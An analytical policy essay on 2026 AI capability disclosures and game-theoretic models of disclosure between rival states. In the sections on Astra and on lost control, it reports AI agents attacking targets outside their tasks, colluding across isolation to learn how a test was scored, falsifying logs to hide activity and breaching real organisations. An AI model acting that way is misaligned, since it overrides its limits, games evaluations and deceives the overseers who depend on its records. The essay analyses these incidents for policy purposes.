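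Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms.

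In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. Epoch's results make it unlikely that the April warning was marketing where exploitation is concerned, though a sceptic could read the quick release that way. The results don't show whether the new safeguards worked.

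### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber capability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the model had reached Critical. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

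The August statement committed OpenAI to very little. A company could honestly say "cannot rule out" whether it thought the chance was 5 per cent or 90. Like the inspectors in Iraq, OpenAI's testers could prove more easily that something was present than that it was absent. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing power. AISI found that Mythos kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit of the test.

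The September statement was a definite claim, but OpenAI had set the threshold, judged the result and announced it. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Ordinary customers cannot check the claim, because a model that refuses to attack a network looks much like one that is unable to.

AISI again provided some outside evidence by testing a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. These figures measure both a model's skill and its tendency to exceed its instructions, so they support OpenAI's warning but do not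 confirm that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### Two true scores for one model

On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model as it works.

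OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of its higher score, 99.9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent in July. Comparing those two scores makes Astra look more than three times as good, but on the foundation's like-for-like figure it is about twice as good. These scores don't show how Opus 5 would have done with equivalent help from Anthropic.

The lower score is the right score for comparing companies or measuring progress. A foreign analyst who wants to know what OpenAI can do with Astra should give more weight to the higher one, because OpenAI can use its own software whenever it likes. The US Army's 1984 missile interception was similarly hard to interpret, because the hit was real but the Army had made the target easier to find.

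### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

No outsider can repeat the measurement without seeing the company's internal records. But the two figures together are more informative than either alone. Suppose that Claude really led 15 per cent of the work in August. Suppose also that the rating model recognised 90 per cent of that work correctly, but wrongly credited Claude with 15 per cent of the work that people had led. It would then report

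0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 26 per cent.

A rater with that error rate would have reported at least 15 per cent in February even if Claude had led nothing, but Anthropic reported less than 1 per cent. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, a constant error rate cannot explain most of the rise. The exact level is still uncertain because it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development and let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. The figure strengthened his case because it was evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. It also gave customers and investors reason to think that Claude was very good at difficult work.

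### Two admissions of lost control

Both companies also disclosed that they had failed to contain their own systems. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that someone had broken into it that month. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills.

On 26 August OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each published a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

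OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret, because the victim had already announced it and held its own records. Outsiders had a harder time checking what the agents had done inside OpenAI's systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which investigators partly rely on to reconstruct events. VOA also reports that the Australian government itself later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

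On 30 July Anthropic admitted that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. The affected organisations could check their own machines to see what had happened, but the public had to rely on Anthropic for the number of incidents.

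These admissions are easier to believe than Iraq's 2002 denial, because they exposed the companies to investigation and embarrassment. When an AI system breaks into a real company, it shows both that its developers lost control of it and that it is capable of such an attack. A rival government could read the same report as proof that American laboratories are careless, that their models are powerful, or both.

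### Why the companies spoke

Companies seldom explain their commercial reasons, so the motives below are inferences from the circumstances.

| Disclosure | Commercial motive | Legal motive | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Show that Anthropic had the strongest model | Weak | Have flaws repaired before attackers found them |
| Astra at Critical | Advertise the model and explain limits on its use | OpenAI had published rules that it had to be seen to follow | Justify restricting access |
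| Claude's research share | Impress customers and investors | Weak | Warn about the pace of development |
| Hugging Face reports | Limit the damage after the victim had spoken | Reporting duties and the risk of investigation | Help others prevent a repeat |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Speak before someone else did | The same | The same |

Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, describes similar pressures on young weapons firms. Chapman, who invests in such firms, writes that they publicise their technology because they cannot otherwise find government buyers, industrial partners or money. Even when a product fails, rivals can learn from its advertisements which problems American engineers are trying to solve. He notes that the Soviet Union used contractors' promotional material to estimate what American spy satellites could see. He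 proposes classifying more technology earlier and giving far more investors and founders security clearances. That would suit AI companies poorly because they sell to the public and need outsiders to repair flawed software.

Some Chinese observers treat Anthropic's warnings as part of its brand. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company's public limits on how the US Defense Department may use its models became markers of its responsible image. When Anthropic refused to drop those limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its technology. That open conflict with the White House, six weeks before the Mythos announcement, makes it hard to see the announcement as American state strategy. Senior officials had cleared every word of Gilpatric's 1961 speech, whereas Anthropic mentioned only discussions with officials about the model's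 offensive and defensive abilities, though it also said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

### What to disclose about models used inside a company

The public can test AI models that are for sale, within the limits of their safeguards, but knows little about the models that laboratories use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should report about these models. Its list covers any model that does sensitive work within the company, such as conducting AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also use it.

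| Subject | Example of what a developer would report | Danger of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in fields such as hacking | Competitors learn of a new model and speed up their own work |
| Use | How long models work without human direction | Competitors learn the company's methods |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors models, and how it has tested the monitoring | Attackers, or a model with harmful goals, learn how to evade it |
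| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what | Managers avoid looking for problems they would have to publish |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. If developers will not report everything, they should at least say what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure does not measure this, because a person might review all or very little of the work that Claude leads.

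California's SB 53 already requires some disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law does not specify what a developer must reveal about its internal models, and much of the reporting goes to officials rather than the public.

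Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's report, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would remain on record. This is weak reassurance when no outsider can find out that the statement is false. They cite a recent METR report as a better approach. For that report, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) let METR examine the strongest models they had in-house, and an evaluator with that access can contradict the company. Foreign governments would still have to decide whether to trust an American evaluator.

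### Responses in Washington and allied capitals

In June the American government cut off foreign access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news summaries, says that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew two models completely. MEXC also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks, which concerned Fable 5 and a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

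MEXC's account is second-hand. If officials acted because of the suspected access, they were protecting a capability that the April announcement had made famous. If they acted because of the failed safeguards, the June release mattered more than the announcement. The withdrawal did not last, and by October Anthropic was offering a newer version of Mythos to approved security professionals.

American allies responded mainly with warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, said that frontier models could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) writes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that vulnerability reports had since reached record levels, but no matching rise in attacks had appeared by mid-September.

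### Responses in Beijing

In the spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company immediately refused, according to a New York Times story cited in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. This is the Chinese response that most clearly followed from the disclosure, because the representative probably would not have asked for Mythos without having heard of it. The request does not show that the Chinese government was behind it.

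Chinese commentators generally accepted that the capability was real. One, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, saw the announcement as a gamble that people would strengthen their defences only if they knew about the threat. In *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, written from a research institute in Beijing, Li (2026) thought the breakthrough might intensify competition between states.

By August, Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by The Next Web. The officials also resented being unable to use it for ordinary purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that Beijing had no immediate plan to act against American AI companies but was preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved first. The options included sanctions and a list of restricted firms. These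 would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, made the clearest official statement in September. Writing in the journal of the country's internet regulator, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He said that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

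Chen's article shows that a senior official was willing to endorse the American companies' claims in public, but not that the companies changed his mind. His ministry may have learned about such models from its own spies or from Chinese engineers, who were building strong models themselves. He also had reasons to stress the danger, because he used the same article to attack American export controls and closed AI systems. None of these accounts describes a change in what the Chinese government buys. Nor do they contain evidence of what Chinese leaders believed before April, and without such evidence, no one can tell how far the disclosures changed their beliefs.

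The day after Chen's article appeared, the same regulator issued a new version of its AI guidance, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The July incidents may have influenced the new version, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection because the regulator released it at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, an annual event.

Beijing has rejected accusations about its own conduct. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said performed at a world-class level on several tests. American officials accused the company of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Chinese commerce ministry replied that companies in both countries do this. In November Britain's cyber security agency said China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking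 by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissing this as a smear and calling for new rules under the United Nations.

### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it AI. Neither passage names a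 company, a model or an incident, so the agreement cannot be traced to any one disclosure.

Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi instead called for AI to remain under human control. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next talks, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would teach each government something about how the other judges its own models, even if neither revealed what those models can do.

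The incident channel would require governments to quickly disclose weaknesses to a rival. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an alert might follow if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

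## What deliberate disclosure of AI capabilities would do between rival states

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 is for AI incidents. A government might also want its rival to know that it leads in AI, that it has found a military use for AI, or that it has limited what its AI may do. Companies made most of the AI disclosures of 2026, so the arguments about disclosure by governments rest mainly on formal models and comparisons with older weapons.

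| What a state discloses | Belief it should change | Rival's likely best response | Main cost to the discloser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead in capability | That the rival would win a confrontation | Copy and speed up if the gap is small; bargain, spy or sabotage if it is large | Theft, a faster race, perhaps preventive attack |
| A specific military use | That an attack would work | Repair the weakness or build more weapons | The capability loses value |
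| A loss-of-control failure | That such AI is safe to use | Check its own systems, or press on while the discloser pauses | Lost time, and help for attackers |
| Limits and safeguards | That the discloser is planning an attack or cannot control its AI | Relax if it can verify the claim, otherwise ignore it | Inspections expose secrets |

### How AI differs from a missile

A state that proves its lead in AI by releasing a model may shorten that lead, because a rival that can use the model can train its own on the answers. A rival can also narrow the gap by stealing a trained model. Stolen missile plans save a country some research but still leave it with a missile to build, whereas a trained model is a file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original on any sufficiently powerful set of chips.

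AI also changes faster than most weapons. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a state discloses a new AI capability, the rest of the world may have it within a few months. By contrast, Soviet engineers took until the mid-1980s to build submarines as quiet as the US Navy had feared in the 1960s.

If a rival trails by four months and both sides improve at the same pace, the leader stays four months ahead, but it has each new capability to itself for only that long. In bargaining, a rival asked for a permanent concession can therefore refuse and wait until it has the same capability. The four-month estimate is for models, however, and a weapon built around a model also needs chips, sensors and trained crews, which take longer to copy.

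A rival that patches a software flaw found by an AI is still exposed to other flaws the AI may find. Its only defense against those is to search its own software first with a similar AI.

Finally, a claim about AI is hard to check. In 1961 Soviet officers could compare what Gilpatric said with the number of missiles their country had built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. For example, a rival who had heard only one of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores could have badly misjudged OpenAI's lead.

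### Announcing a lead

The best reason to disclose a lead is to stop a rival from starting a confrontation that it would lose. Rendall and his co-authors warn that two states may each expect to win because they judge AI's effect on the military balance differently. A state may also enter a crisis weaker than it believes because a rival's hackers have broken into its systems without its knowledge.

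The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a broader case for openness in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. To reduce this uncertainty, she thinks it would be enough for rivals to see test results, the scale of training and how much computing power each side uses, without governments publishing their models.

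Kreps also concludes that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. This does not follow from the value of openness, since states could be just as open while moving slowly. She also acknowledges that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides may be safer if both disclose, but a state that discloses alone gives its rival an advantage.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger. He thinks companies are already cutting corners on safety to keep up with each other, and he expects states to do the same. If he is right, news of a rival's lead could make a government skip precautions it would otherwise have taken.

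### Race models with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a model. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

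Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Safety can change a team's score by at most 1 and capability can change it by up to µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, success is now less likely, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at

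s = µ / 2e,

or at 1 if that figure is above 1. Here s is exactly 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose unless it cuts back on safety, so it chooses s = c / (1 + e), which is c/2 in this example. The stronger team still wins. On average, the stronger of two teams has a capability of two thirds of µ, or 1.33, so its average safety is 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

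If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. To overtake the leader, the follower must set its safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the follower, where s is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win would be worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. When e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42 per cent.

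| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A state that tests its own models is closest to the private-information case, and disclosure would move it towards the public-information case. In the table, this move usually raises the risk between bitter enemies but can lower it between milder ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

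The effect of disclosure depends on the gap between the leader and the follower, which the averages don't show. With e = 1 and µ = 2, suppose the leader's capability is 1.9 and the follower's is 1.8. With private information the leader feels safe and the risk is 5 per cent, but once both know how close they are, it rises to 90 per cent. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, disclosure cuts the risk from 40 per cent to zero, because the follower has no hope of catching up. In this model a government should want its rival to learn of a large lead but not of a small one. A rival that knows this would take silence as a sign of a small lead.

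Disclosure is more dangerous if it lets rivals copy the leader, which the model leaves out. If a leader that is 0.8 ahead proves its lead in a way that lets the follower copy half of it, the gap falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent. An announcement may also persuade more states to join the race. With five teams instead of two, and e and µ still at 1 and 2, the risk under public information rises from 42 to 67 per cent. But teams in the model cannot negotiate, inspect each other or stop after a warning, so the percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

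*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the idea to states that are introducing a dangerous military technology. In the earlier model, the state with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The paper's main change is to let races vary in how decisive they are, so a small lead may raise the chance of winning a lot or only a little. In the new model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

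For example, suppose that two equally matched states each have a safety level of 0.8 and place no value on the other's victory. Each has a half chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, to each. One of them considers cutting its safety to 0.7 to gain a small lead. If the lead raises its chance of winning to only 55 per cent, the value of the race to it falls to 0.385, but if the same lead raises its chance to 90 per cent, the value rises to 0.63 and the state gains from the cut.

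Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about rivals lowers risk when states discover they are far apart in capability, because they then compete less. It raises risk when states discover they are close, as in the example with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8.

Both models suggest that a government should be careful how it describes a lead. Saying that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world makes the race look more decisive and gives a rival more reason to cut corners. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American boast about winning that race could help to start it.

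*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a rivalry in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A disclosure that helps it catch up would remove this restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some technical discoveries if the lagging state gives up another, more dangerous kind of technology. The leader must first reveal enough to show that its discoveries are worth having.

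### When a lead looks like a threat

A rival that learns it is falling behind may try to stop the leader by force. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains why it might hurry. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to a tenth. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country cannot afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. The leader could afford that defense if AI cut the price of its interceptors to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. It could also afford enough satellites and underwater drones to look for the rival's submarines.

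Pimpale gives the lagging state three options. It could build more missiles, but each missile might cost more than the leader would spend to defeat it. It could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign. Or it could sabotage the leader's AI by corrupting training data, cutting off supplies or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Sabotage works only before the leader has trained the models that matter. A government that announces a growing lead therefore tells its rival that the time left for sabotage is running out.

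James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that this fear is exaggerated. To disarm a nuclear power, thousands of machines would have to work together on the first attempt, and no one could rehearse the whole attack. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's country. The United States is far richer than North Korea and has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has much less reason to attack when it learns that another state is ahead in AI, and the leading state gains less from announcing its lead.

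Fearon argues persuasively that a leading state could not be sure of disarming its rival. But he accepts that AI might make a first strike against current forces more likely to succeed, and that the other side would respond with new weapons and riskier ways of controlling them. A frightened government would also act on its beliefs even if they were wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, therefore advises a leading state not to oversell the military promise of AGI. He concedes that Washington has little influence compared with companies that need to excite investors.

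Mueller expects deterrence to work best against large, obvious attacks, because the attacker would risk a major war. Covert sabotage is harder to deter, since the leading state may not be able to prove who did it. A state that is losing the race might even accept retaliation in kind if it would lose less than it destroyed. It might also avoid violence altogether. Mueller thinks China could be content to let American firms reach AGI first, spy on them, and then try to put the technology to better use. Any disclosure about what works would help such a rival decide where to look.

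### Revealing a military use

A state can deter more directly by revealing a specific military use of AI, such as finding submarines or controlling a swarm of drones. The rival should conclude that an attack it was considering would fail. Its best response is to look for a countermeasure, which could take ten years if it has to replace submarines that satellites can find.

Green and Long's two conditions for revealing a secret also apply to AI, but they are harder to judge. If a rival patches a software flaw after it is revealed, a state with a strong general model may be able to find another quickly, which favours disclosure. But the rival may have a similar model to help it design the countermeasure, which favours secrecy. During the four months for which a skill may stay exclusive, the disclosing state is better placed to find new flaws, and its rival is less able to counter them. After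 that, the advantage depends on which state has more chips and engineers.

Fearon gives a reason to doubt that a demonstration of AI proves a state has a working weapon. An AI system may produce a brilliant idea for coordinating drones, but factories still have to make the drones and soldiers have to learn to use them, and each step involves thousands of decisions. A rival who sees only the model's test results learns only about the first step, producing the idea. To deter anyone, the state would have to show the finished system, which takes longer and reveals more.

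A rival is also likely to make the opposite mistake and see a military capability in a civilian one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The Chinese researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. An American firm that advertises a model to customers may therefore alarm Chinese officers unintentionally, and without any decision by the White House.

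Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control scholars writing in the RAND collection, propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Both can run the same software, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a small "AI cartel" that would require military systems to use separate hardware, isolated networks or a technical marker. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. American and Soviet engineers at first launched missiles and spacecraft from similar sites, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos, and the difference was visible by satellite.

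The weakness of the precedent is that both countries buried their missiles to protect them, so they gave up nothing by making them recognisable. A marker in software gives its owner no such protection, and a state preparing a surprise would be the most likely to remove it.

### Admitting a failure

A government that tells its rival about losing control of an AI system wants to change what the rival believes about the technology, not about the government's own strength. If the United States and China train their models in similar ways, an American agent that escapes its limits is evidence that Chinese agents might do the same.

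Rendall et al. describe three risks in an AI race, which are that a rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI altogether. One state can gain at the other's expense by winning, but both would suffer if people lost control of AI. Brundage adds that the Soviet Union and the United States built their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban crisis had frightened them. An honest report of a small AI accident might prompt similar cooperation with less danger. The United States set a precedent in 1962 when it disclosed the locks on its nuclear weapons.

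The rival's best response to a failure also depends on what the discloser does next. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops training for three months to fix the problem. A rival that carries on would cut the gap to one month. It would pause as well only if it believed it would otherwise suffer the same failure, and that the damage would outweigh the three months gained. In Armstrong's model, narrowing the gap makes both sides cut their precautions, so a disclosed accident could make another more likely.

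Officials may also suspect a trick. A leading state that wanted its rival to slow down would have a strong motive to invent or exaggerate dangers, and Chinese commentators have already treated one American company's warnings as advertising. A report is more persuasive if it names victims who can check their own records, as Hugging Face could in July 2026, or if the discloser visibly gives something up. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that September, it lost time to both American and Chinese competitors, which a company would be unlikely to do just to mislead Beijing.

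A rival that believes the report may still see only an opportunity. It may conclude that the other side's AI is unreliable in a crisis and push harder. It may also learn how to reproduce the failure. Rendall and his co-authors note that hostile users can manipulate even the most advanced models. A government can reduce this danger by describing the failure and how to detect it, while withholding the exact inputs that caused it. It cannot always fix the fault before disclosing it, as programmers can with ordinary software flaws, because developers do not yet know how to make AI systems obey reliably.

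### Showing limits and restraint

It is hardest for a state to convince a rival that it cannot or will not do something, as Iraq found in 2002. The problem is worse for AI. Patell and Guest write that the rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous ability or would refuse to use it, and that the state has no other powerful systems.

It is hard for a state to prove that its models will refuse certain requests or that it has no secret systems. Anyone who holds a trained model's file can easily undo the training that makes it refuse, so an inspector who sees a model refuse learns little about what a copy would do. Secret systems are somewhat easier to rule out, because training them takes large numbers of advanced chips. Brundage suggests that states account for how they use their chips until the unexplained remainder is small enough to ignore. If a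 country has a million chips and explains 950,000 of them, the other 50,000 can be ignored only if they could not train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. The number of chips that can safely be ignored falls as engineers learn to do more with each one.

Vaynman and Volpe think that inspectors could not tell military uses of AI from civilian ones without seeing algorithms, training data and military plans. Nuclear inspectors could visit a reactor and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks, but AI is used throughout a country's economy and army, so inspecting it would reveal much more. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are similar and inspections reveal too much. Brundage is more hopeful that new auditing methods could check particular claims without exposing everything else, though he notes that past arms control agreements took years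 of research and negotiation.

Patell and Guest ask what a leading state could do if it expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting power to get its way on everything. They do not assume that AI will provide such an advantage, but they worry that China or Russia might fear it enough to attack first. They therefore look for ways the United States could show restraint, their term for not using the advantage to destroy another state.

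The basic model has two states. State A will gain a decisive advantage unless state B attacks now. Each state loses c in a war. If B waits and A exploits its advantage, B loses V, which is greater than c. B should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above c/V. If B would lose 40 in a war and 100 if exploited, the threshold is 40 per cent.

That chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether A will get it, and whether A would use it against B. If B puts each of these at 50 per cent, the combined chance is 12.5 per cent and B waits. If A then proves its lead so convincingly that B raises the first to 100 per cent and the second to 90, the combined chance becomes 45 per cent and B attacks. To prevent this, A has to bring the third figure down from 50 to below about 44 per cent. In this example, a state that reveals its strength also has to reassure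 its rival, but it does not need to convince it completely.

Reassurance is difficult because an aggressive state would offer it too. Suppose A would gain 100 from dominating B and lose 20 in reputation from breaking a public promise not to. An aggressive A would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it. The promise would restrain A only if A would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Spending money in advance would not make the reassurance credible either. In most crises, a state can show that it cares about the outcome by spending resources, but here an aggressive state would willingly spend them too, because it has the most to gain from keeping B from reacting until it is ready.

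Patell and Guest see two further obstacles. In what they call the power shift problem, a promise that looks expensive today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. In the type shift problem, a president who would never have exploited an advantage may be succeeded by one who would.

They prefer penalties that would take effect after a betrayal. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States could also build weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy attacks first, or that switch off when they cross a border. These ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet and on giving up sovereignty, which no American government has shown a willingness to do. More ordinary steps include giving Congress a role in approving first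 strikes and adding rules to the published documents that tell AI models how to behave.

Even these steps could raise suspicion. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for secret weapons designed by AI, a foreign reader might take it as evidence that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits of reassurance probably outweigh this risk, because a new rule is weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Mueller is more sceptical about how much reassurance can achieve while a state is visibly racing, since rivals tend to trust actions more than words and to notice whatever fits their suspicions. He also says reassurance conflicts with defence, because a leading state that protects its data centres against sabotage takes away its rival's best means of holding it to its promises.

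### Choosing a channel

A government can release a model to the public, brief its rival in private, or let an outside body test the system and report.

| Channel | What the rival can check | What may leak | Who else learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Whatever the safeguards allow | Answers that rivals can train on; the whole model if it is open | Everyone |
| Private briefing | Little, unless it can set the test | What the discloser chooses to show | No one, at first |
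| Third-party testing | The result, if it trusts the tester | Whatever the tester sees and fails to protect | Depends on what the tester publishes |

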